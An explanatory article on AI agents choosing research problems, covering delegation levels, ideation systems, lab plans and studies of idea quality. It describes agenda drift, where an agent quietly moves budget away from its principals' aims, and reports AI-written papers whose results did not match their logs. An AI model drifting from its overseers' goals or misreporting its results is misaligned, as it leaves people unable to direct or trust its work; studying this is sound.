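# Risks of letting AI systems choose which research problems to pursue

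## What does it mean for an AI system to choose a research problem?

Problem selection means deciding which research question to work on, before deciding how to answer it. In most of science, the people who run laboratories make this decision, influenced by funders and referees. AI systems now do some of this work by proposing hypotheses for biologists to test and topics for machine-learning papers. In a few experiments, they have also written their own lists of questions and picked one.

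These systems build on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and that developers then train to follow instructions. A research agent is a language model that carries out research steps with little or no human help, using tools such as a code editor, web search and computers for running experiments. AI companies want to use these agents in fields including alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

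Machine-learning researchers measure progress with benchmarks, fixed tests that yield a score. The score is usually a proxy metric, a stand-in for a quality that people care about but cannot measure directly, such as honesty. To see whether an improvement carries over beyond the test that produced it, they may keep a held-out benchmark, which the researcher or agent doing the work never sees. Scores work best on crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria, such as writing a proof that a computer can check. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and experts may disagree about the result. Deciding whether a question deserves a year of work is a fuzzy task, even if the answer would be easy to score. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes a related practical difference between mathematics and biomedicine. Checking a candidate answer in mathematics takes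 almost no resources, so a system can generate and score enormous numbers of them, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

### Five levels of delegation

Suppose a team of alignment researchers is worried about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. At the lowest level of delegation, the team gives an agent a fully designed experiment to run. The agent is told to ask the model 1,000 factual questions that the team has chosen, object to every correct answer, and count how often the model backs down. The agent writes the code and reports the rate.

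One level up, the team delegates the method. It asks the agent to bring the rate down without making the model worse at anything else, and the agent decides whether to change the training data, the reward or the standing instructions. *EurekAgent* (2026) describes software for this arrangement. People supply a problem description, a hidden scoring script and budgets for time and money, and the agents choose their own strategy within those limits.

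If the team asks the agent *why* the model backs down, the team still chooses what to explain but lets the agent choose the hypotheses. The agent might propose that human raters rewarded agreement during training, or that the model treats any objection as new evidence, and then design experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

At the fourth level, the team says only that it wants models to be honest with users, and the agent chooses which problem to work on. It may conclude that sycophancy is a minor matter and that invented citations deserve the effort. This is problem selection in the strict sense. At the fifth level, the agent also controls the budget. It receives a year's computing allowance and divides it among sycophancy, invented citations and deliberate deception, shifting the shares as results come in. The agent is then running a research agenda, meaning a set of questions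 pursued over time and the share of effort each receives. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use the term "direction-setting" for deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. They propose that companies disclose how much computing power agents may allocate at their own discretion, which is a fair measure of how much control over the research agenda a company has handed over.

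Control of a budget makes agenda drift possible on a large scale. Agenda drift is a gradual change in what a research programme works on, away from the purpose that its principals (the people on whose behalf it runs) set and without their deciding on it. In the example, invented citations are easy to count but deception is not, so each month the agent moves a little more computing power to the work that shows progress. After a year, research on deception receives almost nothing, though nobody decided that it should. If the team had met in June and dropped deception because another laboratory was covering it, the agenda would have changed just as much, but this would not have been drift, because the principals would have decided on the change. A change of any size can be drift, even one that improves the agenda.

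Most published scales of AI autonomy don't separate out the choice of research question. Two surveys from 2026 use scales from L0 to L4, and both rate the AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts it at L2, because people keep the authority to verify and accept its results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) puts it at L4, because its results feed back into its next step. Neither rating shows who picked the topic. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) replaces the single number with separate questions about who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who carries it out, and who determines whether the evidence supports the claim. The most useful division for problem selection is in Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), which separates setting the research area, choosing a specific question within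 it, and selecting which outputs to report. The last decision is easy to overlook, but someone who lets an agent run a hundred projects and publishes three has also selected problems, after the work was done.

### Two designs for generating ideas

Ideation is the stage of research that generates candidate questions, hypotheses or methods. Two well-known systems automate it in quite different ways.

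*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name from the company Sakana AI and several universities. Each run begins with a template, a small working program that trains a simple model, for instance on the works of Shakespeare. A language model then writes down an idea, a plan for testing it, and its own scores for how interesting, novel and feasible the idea is. It criticises and rewrites the idea over several rounds and adds it to an archive, which it consults before proposing the next one. The system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and discards ideas too close to existing work. For each remaining idea, a coding assistant plans and runs the experiments, making up to four attempts to repair a failure and replanning up to five times based on the results. It then writes the paper section by section, and an automated reviewer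 scores the manuscript using the guidelines of a leading conference.

People set the broad direction and supply the template at the start. Lu and colleagues say the system can freely explore any direction from there, but if the template is a program that trains a toy model in a few minutes, it can't investigate most questions. The reviewer's scores for finished papers can also go back into the archive and help shape the next idea. On 500 real conference submissions, the reviewer's balanced accuracy was 65%, against 66% for a human baseline. However, it accepted 31% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for humans, and a lenient reviewer is likely to prolong weak lines of work. Fujimura points out that people also made a choice at the end with the system's successor, when its developers selected the most promising complete paper to submit to a workshop.

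Google's Co-Scientist starts from a scientist's goal, in ordinary language, with whatever constraints the scientist adds. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, explain how a supervising agent turns the goal into a plan with explicit criteria and hands tasks to specialised agents. A generation agent reads the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists. A reflection agent reviews them for correctness and novelty, and a proximity agent groups near-duplicates. A ranking agent then runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs, a simulated debate decides each match, and the results feed an Elo rating, the system chess players use. In the standard Elo formula a hypothesis with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

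$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The winner gains points and the loser drops them, with larger swings for upsets. An evolution agent combines and rewrites the leaders, which re-enter the tournament, and a meta-review agent collects the recurring criticisms and passes them back to the others.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose the longer the system ran. But language models judge the matches, so a rising rating means that later hypotheses win more often with these judges, and Gottweis and colleagues caution that the rating isn't based on independent ground truth. When experts compared the system's output with that of three other models on 11 goals, it ranked best, averaging 2.36, where random ordering would give 2.5.

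People make choices at more points in Co-Scientist than in the AI Scientist. A human scientist sets the goal, can suggest hypotheses or redirect the search while it runs, and picks what to test in the laboratory. In a search for new uses of existing drugs, the researchers restricted the system to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. Oncologists received the thirty top-ranked candidates for one of these cancers, acute myeloid leukaemia; five were tested, and three of the five inhibited cancer cells in culture. In another trial, researchers asked how certain mobile pieces of bacterial DNA spread across species. Their group had already found the answer but not yet published it, and the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched it after two days. This is strong evidence about how well the system chooses a hypothesis, but no evidence about how well it chooses a question, because the researchers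 already knew that this question had an answer and that the answer mattered, which is most of what someone selecting a problem has to find out.

### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

Many of the most impressive results still begin with a problem that people picked. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name from Google's cloud division, in which a human researcher defines the challenge and agents do everything else. The agents list the limitations of the best existing method, generate ideas to overcome them and sort these by novelty. They try the leading ideas on part of the benchmark before running the full one, then remove components one at a time to see which of them matter. In the tests, each challenge was to beat the results of a paper accepted by a leading conference. The system did so for 86 of 107 papers, with an average relative improvement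 of 25.2%. Each problem came with an existing method and a benchmark for comparison, and a committee had already judged it worth publishing.

Mathematics looks similar. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira's *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), OpenAI set about ten thousand agents to work in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. After 88 hours, the agents had proved that the equations can break down in finite time when an outside force drives the fluid. The question had been on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of prize problems since 2000. The paper also reports that OpenAI later said the same model had resolved more than 100 other open problems across most areas of mathematics. Mathematicians had already posed these problems, so there too the questions came from people.

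A few experiments have gone further. In one, Fujimura set the area in one or two sentences, left the question to a coding agent, and reported every run. In five consecutive runs on a laptop, the agent wrote 77 candidate questions, selected one each time, and produced a finished paper without research advice. The thirteen earlier development runs reveal more about how the instructions may have shaped the candidates. When the instructions welcomed "problems of the AI era", 9 of 16 candidates from one model and 8 of 11 from another were about AI or tools for it. When Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and suggested societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates were about those. In one run, nearly half the candidates concerned compression, storage or caching, which resembled the resource limits in that run's instructions. These were not controlled comparisons, because models and other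 instructions also changed between runs, and Fujimura did the classifying. They still suggest that a person who sets only the area may make more of the choice than it seems, perhaps without meaning to.

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a scope, anything from a narrow topic to a whole field, and told them to make progress and not stop, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and estimated that checking the rest would take them months. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) is less favourable about agents working alone. It describes them as having a limited "ideation radius" and short-sightedly pursuing the nearest improvement, and it proposes pairing them with human researchers.

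Inside the AI companies, agents have taken over carrying out research much faster than choosing its direction. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026); Pistillo and colleagues give 5.7 for November. Agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, as Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Yet OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and it found that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. That fraction is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because a decision takes few words and planning would be a small share of the text even if agents had considerable influence.

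Anthropic's figures need similar care. Its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. On the scale used, "leads" means that an agent completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. Pistillo and colleagues take the rise to mean that important high-level decisions are increasingly passing to agents, but a person still makes the request, and the same report acknowledges elsewhere that people set the higher-level directions. A team building a language model for mathematics found the same unevenness when it rated its own work in *ZGCM-1* (2026). Running experiments reached the fourth of five levels of autonomy, while designing learning algorithms reached only the second. The top level, at which AI also identifies the research objectives, is included as a reference point that nobody claims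 to have reached.

### What the laboratories plan

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that works under human supervision. Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*, summarising coverage in Fortune, adds that this system would generate research questions as well as run experiments. The two descriptions are compatible, and together they imply that OpenAI plans to reach the fourth level of delegation by March 2028.

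The company's leaders have softened the goal. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "a whole research lab in a data center" but wants "people in charge and setting the goals", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. In a later post, he and the chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected full automation as an aim and described people and machines working in tandem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

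Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It says this trend, if it continues far enough, could lead to a system that designs its own successor, though this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that, of three scenarios Anthropic set out, the company considers the one in which people keep control of model research most likely. Jack Clark, who heads the company's institute, told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 there will more likely than not be a system that can make a better version of itself completely autonomously when told to. A person would still have set the goal, but it would be so broad that the system would choose every research question within it.

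The companies have not said publicly which decisions they will keep for themselves. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions" but has not named them.

### Why delegate the choice at all

The most obvious reason to let an AI system choose research problems is that researchers' time is scarce. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for a person. Pistillo and colleagues connect this figure with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If people's share of a project takes a fraction $h$ of its original duration and agents shrink everything else towards zero, the whole project can go at most $1/h$ times as fast. A team that spends a tenth of its time deciding what to do next can therefore speed up at most tenfold if it keeps making those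 decisions itself. The 80% figure includes waits for every kind of human input, including routine approvals, so it doesn't measure how much of the delay comes from choosing problems. Still, the pressure to delegate that choice grows as the other steps get faster.

Another reason to let AI systems choose research problems is scale. Gottweis and colleagues note that scientific problems demand ever deeper specialisation, while some of the best ideas come from connecting distant fields. A system that can search across disciplines may notice questions that a specialist would miss. It can also pursue many questions at once. The AI Scientist could produce hundreds of papers in a week, and having people approve each topic would be the slowest part of the process. Handing over the choice would still leave work for people, however. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46%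 of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

Lu and colleagues put the cost of a complete paper at under $15 in 2024. At that price, trying a question can be cheaper than holding a meeting about it, but this becomes less likely as experiments grow. By August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. At those rates, a badly chosen question wastes a significant amount of money, so someone has to compare it with the alternatives.

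OpenAI gives another reason: an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. The company says it cannot assume that safety work will keep pace with its models' capabilities. If agents speed up the building of more capable models while people still have to pick each alignment problem, safety work falls further behind, so leaving that choice to people is also risky.

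## How good are the research ideas that AI systems propose?

The arguments for delegation assume that AI systems propose questions worth working on. Researchers have tested this by asking experts to rate AI ideas alongside human ones, and by carrying the ideas out. One set of ideas went through both tests. Experts rated the AI ideas higher than the human ones, but that advantage disappeared once people had carried the ideas out.

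### Ideas on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), a Stanford University study, was the first large comparison of AI research ideas with those of human experts. The team paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, to write one idea each. An AI system also produced ideas, and 79 researchers reviewed both sets without knowing which ideas came from the AI. Some people both wrote and reviewed, so 104 took part in total. Every idea concerned prompting, or how to word instructions to a language model, because such projects need little hardware. The team matched each human idea with an AI idea on the same topic. There were seven topics, including factuality and bias.

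The AI system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. It searched for related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200. It ranked these in a five-round tournament by repeatedly picking the better of two proposals, and the top-ranked ideas went to the reviewers. In a further condition, one of the researchers chose the best AI ideas by hand. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI and human proposals apart were right half the time, no better than guessing.

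On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The hand-picked AI ideas averaged 5.81. When the reviews of each idea are averaged first, so that every idea counts once, the figures are almost the same (5.62 against 4.86) and the difference is still statistically significant. The AI ideas scored a little lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and a little higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but either difference could easily be due to chance.

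The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the AI system was competing with typical ideas from these researchers. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's tests, points out that the study compares two particular procedures for generating and selecting ideas, in which the AI system generated many candidates and each person contributed one. For someone deciding whether to delegate, this is partly fair, since an AI system can easily produce thousands of candidates. But a researcher about to commit a year to a project would also choose from more than one idea.

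The reviewers didn't agree with each other much either. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and checked whether both groups picked the same ideas as best and worst. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.9% for papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10). An idea could therefore score well even if reviewers doubted that anyone could carry it out.

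### The same ideas, carried out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study. The researchers named the topics they preferred, and each was assigned an idea at random. 24 received an AI idea and 19 a human one, without being told which. They could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They had three months, and spent 103 hours on average before submitting their code and a four-page paper. Then 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews.

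| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness stayed almost the same for the human ideas, but each fell by between one and nearly two points for the AI ideas. The drop was significantly larger for the AI ideas on all four scores.

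Whether the human ideas ended up *better* depends on how one counts. If each of the 181 reviews is a separate piece of evidence, the human ideas lead significantly on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and the overall score, though not on novelty. If each idea counts once, with its reviews averaged, none of the differences is significant. The reason is that four or five people reviewed each project, and their reviews aren't independent. When an experiment fails, all of its reviewers are likely to mark it down, so one disappointing result enters the data four or five times. The standard correction for this is the effective sample size,

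$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of reviews, $m$ the number per project and $\rho$ the correlation between two reviews of the same project. If reviewers of the same project agree no more than reviewers of different projects ($\rho = 0$), all 181 reviews count. If they always agree exactly ($\rho = 1$), only the 43 projects do. With a correlation of 0.3, chosen here for illustration, the 181 reviews are worth about 92 independent ones.

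Counting every review separately overstates the evidence. Counting each idea once avoids this problem but leaves 19 ideas in one group and 24 in the other, too few to detect a difference of about half a point when ideas vary so much within each group. The two analyses also used different statistical tests. The first tested only whether AI ideas scored lower, while the second tested for a difference in either direction, which takes more evidence to establish.

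The experiment leaves open whether human ideas are better once someone has carried them out. The evidence that AI ideas lost their advantage is much stronger, because it compares each idea's scores before and after it was carried out, so differences in quality between ideas cancel out. Luck may account for part of the drop. The 24 AI ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness on paper, while AI ideas in the full 2024 study averaged about 5.5, so their first reviewers may have been generous. A second review would then probably have lowered the scores even if nobody had carried out the ideas, but this explains at most about half a point of the 1.9-point drop.

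Si and colleagues also looked into why the scores fell. The researchers who carried out the ideas made about three changes to each one, whether human or AI, all of them to details of the experiments. Six of the AI ideas called for human evaluators, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. The first reviewers of one of these ideas were impressed by its plan to have native speakers of several languages judge the results, and a later reviewer criticised the finished project for having no manual evaluation. Leaving out all six ideas doesn't change the study's conclusions.

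A larger part of the explanation is that reviewers of a proposal tend to assume it will work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Once there were results, almost all the reviewers took them into account. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, high running costs and doubtful measurements, which had hardly come up in reviews of the proposals alone.

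Both studies used ideas from a 2024 model in one narrow area of research, so they are weak evidence about how good the ideas from late-2026 systems are. The difficulty of judging an idea from its description is less likely to depend on which model proposed it.

### A society of 936 agents

A much larger comparison, with far more capable agents, appeared in November 2026 in the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, that the preprint was released with all the papers, code, reviews and chat logs it describes. Maier (2026) describes the comparison in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace, and they wrote 936 studies. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude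 models. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers, so the agents chose questions within topics that people had set.

One evaluation compared 202 of the agents' studies with matched human preprints from the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models rated the full texts, with the authors' names removed. The agents' studies scored about two points higher out of ten for experimental rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence. The human preprints scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 points higher for significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints.

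The other comparison concerned continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. This was the agents' largest line of research. The preprint compares 125 of their studies with 166 papers on the subject that major conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026. It reports that 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. The share that proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method was 76% for the human papers and 11% for the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built, and offered no solution.

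Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents introduced far fewer novel concepts. That is true of the continual-learning comparison, but the human papers there had already passed conference committees that look for new contributions, and the agents' studies had not. The novelty gap was small in the comparison with preprints, which had not been screened this way. The agents also had different incentives from human researchers. In their community, negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported that their main hypothesis held up. Agents that get no extra credit for inventing a method may well stop after diagnosing a problem.

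Selection and incentives probably don't explain everything. Maier reports that where agents and humans had asked the same question, only the humans generalised the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use. This suggests the agents could find a reasonable question but were worse at seeing what else its answer could be used for. The preprint also describes controlled trials in which agents saw each other's scores. The agents crowded around an early leader and explored less, so a good idea that started slowly was less likely to get attention.

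### Smaller tests with recent agents

In Fujimura's experiment, an agent with one of OpenAI's 2026 models chose its own research questions for five papers. Two AI models from other companies each reviewed every paper twice. Their average scores out of 5 were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 2.6 and 2.0 for generality. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the model judged that a reader could partly predict the paper's main answer from the study's design. The agent had picked each question by adding up its own scores for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, so it was selecting for several of the qualities that the reviewers found lacking. A second model criticised the top five candidates in each run. This improved how the agent tested the chosen question, but Fujimura reports that it never changed which question the agent chose. The experiment had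 no human comparison, so it is unclear how people would have done under the same constraints.

When people supply the question, agents often propose research directions similar to those experts would choose. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents proposed directions that closely matched those of the original researchers, but tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. The reviewers knew that an AI had written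 the papers and had their own approach to the question, which may have made them harsher. Still, the agents had less trouble coming up with initial ideas than judging how much evidence an idea needed and when to give up on it.

Results in mathematics are more encouraging for delegation. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes the Station, where agents built on several companies' models share a goal but choose their own directions without a coordinator. People set the agents 12 problems that required constructing an object with particular properties, and two further case studies. The agents obtained new results on five problems, including new arrangements of 604 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions. They also proved theorems that explain how some of the constructions work. The directions they chose were therefore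 good enough to take them beyond the published literature, at least in a field where a computer can check a construction and a bad direction does little harm.

### What the scores measure

Suppose an agent proposes to reduce sycophancy by having the model argue with an imaginary sceptic before every answer. Reviewers have never seen this idea before and give it a high novelty score, but when a team tries it, the model backs down almost as often as before. Another proposal, to remove flattering answers from the training data, gets a low novelty score but halves how often the model backs down. Both scores are accurate, because they measure how far an idea is from what the reviewer already knows.

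The survey by Zhang and colleagues cites a test on seven machine-learning competition problems, in which ratings of how innovative a method was had a correlation of −0.06 with how well it performed, which is practically no relationship. Zhang and colleagues add that the novelty ratings could still be accurate, since effectiveness is a different quality. But novelty ratings depend on how much the reviewer has read. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that an idea wasn't new, and a reviewer who didn't know those papers might have scored the same idea much higher.

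Expert reviewers consider novelty, whether the problem matters, whether the method makes sense and, for finished work, whether the evidence supports the claims. But their judgments are inconsistent, even for complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and around half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A single acceptance for an AI-written paper is therefore weak evidence of quality, especially if the AI system's developers submitted many papers and mention only the one that was accepted.

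AI judges are cheap enough to use on thousands of ideas, but those that read only the text are easily misled by presentation. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three companies' coding agents a field, such as computer vision or operating systems, and let them choose an idea and write a paper about it. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave the papers from Claude Code, the strongest agent, an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human submissions to ICLR averaged 5.42. However, the same AI reviewer could barely tell good papers from weaker ones. It rated accepted human papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52 points.

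When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and experiment logs, average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points, depending on the agent. The researchers then checked all 117 papers by hand and found results or settings that didn't match the underlying files in 5% of the papers from OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those from Claude Code and 77% of those from Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. None of the papers reached the standard of a leading conference. The agents used models from early 2026, which newer ones have since surpassed, so the fabrication rates may be out of date.

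Judging a proposal is harder still, because there is no completed work to inspect. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer is nearly as accurate as people on finished papers, but when Si and colleagues had it separate good ideas from bad ones, it was right only 43.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Their own best AI judge reached 53.3%. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a blind study of 26 pairs of ideas, each made up of a version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the final text preferred the untested rewrite in ten of the pairs, and access to related literature didn't prevent this.

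The novelty gap of 0.39 points in *A Society of AI Scientists* also comes from AI judges that saw only text. In another part of that project, all 21 configurations of text-only judges failed a simple check using text with its words scrambled. This is a reason to trust the continual-learning comparison more on novelty, despite its uneven selection, because it counts specific things that a paper either introduced or didn't.

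Running the experiments gives the best evidence of whether a method works, but it took around a hundred hours of skilled work per idea in the 2025 study. The results depend on the quality of the work as well as the quality of the idea. Zhang and colleagues counted half of their 117 papers as having experiments too small to support much of a conclusion, and in experiments that small a good idea could fail as easily as a bad one. A negative result can also be worth having if the question was important and the experiment was sound.

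None of these measures compares one research problem with another. Si and colleagues matched the topics of the human and AI ideas because models and people might prefer different topics, which would have skewed the comparison of ideas. Models might choose safer topics, for instance. Matching suited the study's purpose, but it also removed any such preference from the results, and that is one of the things a laboratory would need to know about before letting an AI system decide what to study.

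## Can AI systems judge which problems are worth pursuing?

To choose research problems well, an AI system has to come up with good questions and recognise which of its questions are good. The second ability is research taste, which means judging in advance which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. A system can have the first ability without the second. If it writes a hundred questions, ten of them excellent, and picks one at random, it has a 90% chance of missing the excellent ones.

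### Proposing an idea and recognising it

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measured the first ability almost in isolation, with a game like Twenty Questions. A language model tries to work out the main idea of a recent paper it has not seen. It writes multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each answer in advance. A second model, which has a summary of the paper, picks the answers. An answer that the first model gave probability $p$ adds $-\log_2 p$ bits to the total, $K$, so a one-in-two answer adds one bit and a one-in-eight answer adds three. $K$ is also higher if the judge accepts the final idea only some of the time.

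If nobody helped and the model drew the answers at random from its own stated probabilities, it would follow the same path with probability $2^{-K}$. Other paths may lead to the same idea, so

$$P(\text{idea without help}) \geq \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-K}\right]$$

where the average is over runs with help. The test covered 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. The best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits, and an equal mixture of three leading models needed 55.8. For a typical paper, 55.8 bits guarantees the mixture only about one chance in $6 \times 10^{16}$ of producing the idea unaided. The true chance may be higher, and Wen and colleagues did not measure how many bits a human researcher would need to guess a colleague's next paper.

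In this game, a helper that already knows the answer makes all the choices. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't test whether a model can identify which ideas work. A model could need few bits from the helper and still be unable to choose which of its many possible outputs to pursue.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had AI agents propose experiments and choose among them, and scored the two tasks separately. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, each received seven new papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five inexpensive first experiments, once as a single agent and once as a team. The model set a passing threshold for each result, estimated the probability of meeting it, and ranked the five experiments from most to least worth pursuing. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, and three AI auditors assessed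 the results.

The proposals were often good. The AI judges found 194 of 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. The rankings were less impressive. An agent's first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the agent had written down first did about as well, with the agent's choice ahead by only 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank all their proposals in roughly the order they had written them.

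The forecasts had a similar weakness. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment passed, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 scored by a forecast based only on how often such experiments pass. But a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after seeing only the paper and the five short descriptions. The proposing agent had also searched the literature and read the code, but this extra research didn't measurably improve its judgement of its own ideas.

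Every experiment ran regardless of how the agents ranked it, so the rankings had no consequences, and an agent with a real budget might rank ideas more carefully. The study also had no human comparison, so it can't show whether researchers would rank their own first ideas any better.

### Choosing experiments when the goal is fixed

The best evidence in favour of AI judgement comes from tasks where people have already set the goal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each expert or model decided only which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. One coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, carried out all the experiments, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor.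 At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

The main measure compares how much computing a model and the best expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt with this model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

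This is an advantage over strong human competition in a skill that many people expected to remain human for longer, but it is mostly an advantage in speed. Comparing only final scores and ignoring computing time, the models' results relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final solutions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' solutions, so this result reflects the tasks more than a difference between people and machines.

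Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the experts behind the best human attempts first measured how much a result varied between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that. In another test, on four of the problems, the researchers hid the scoring method and the practice scores, and the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores.

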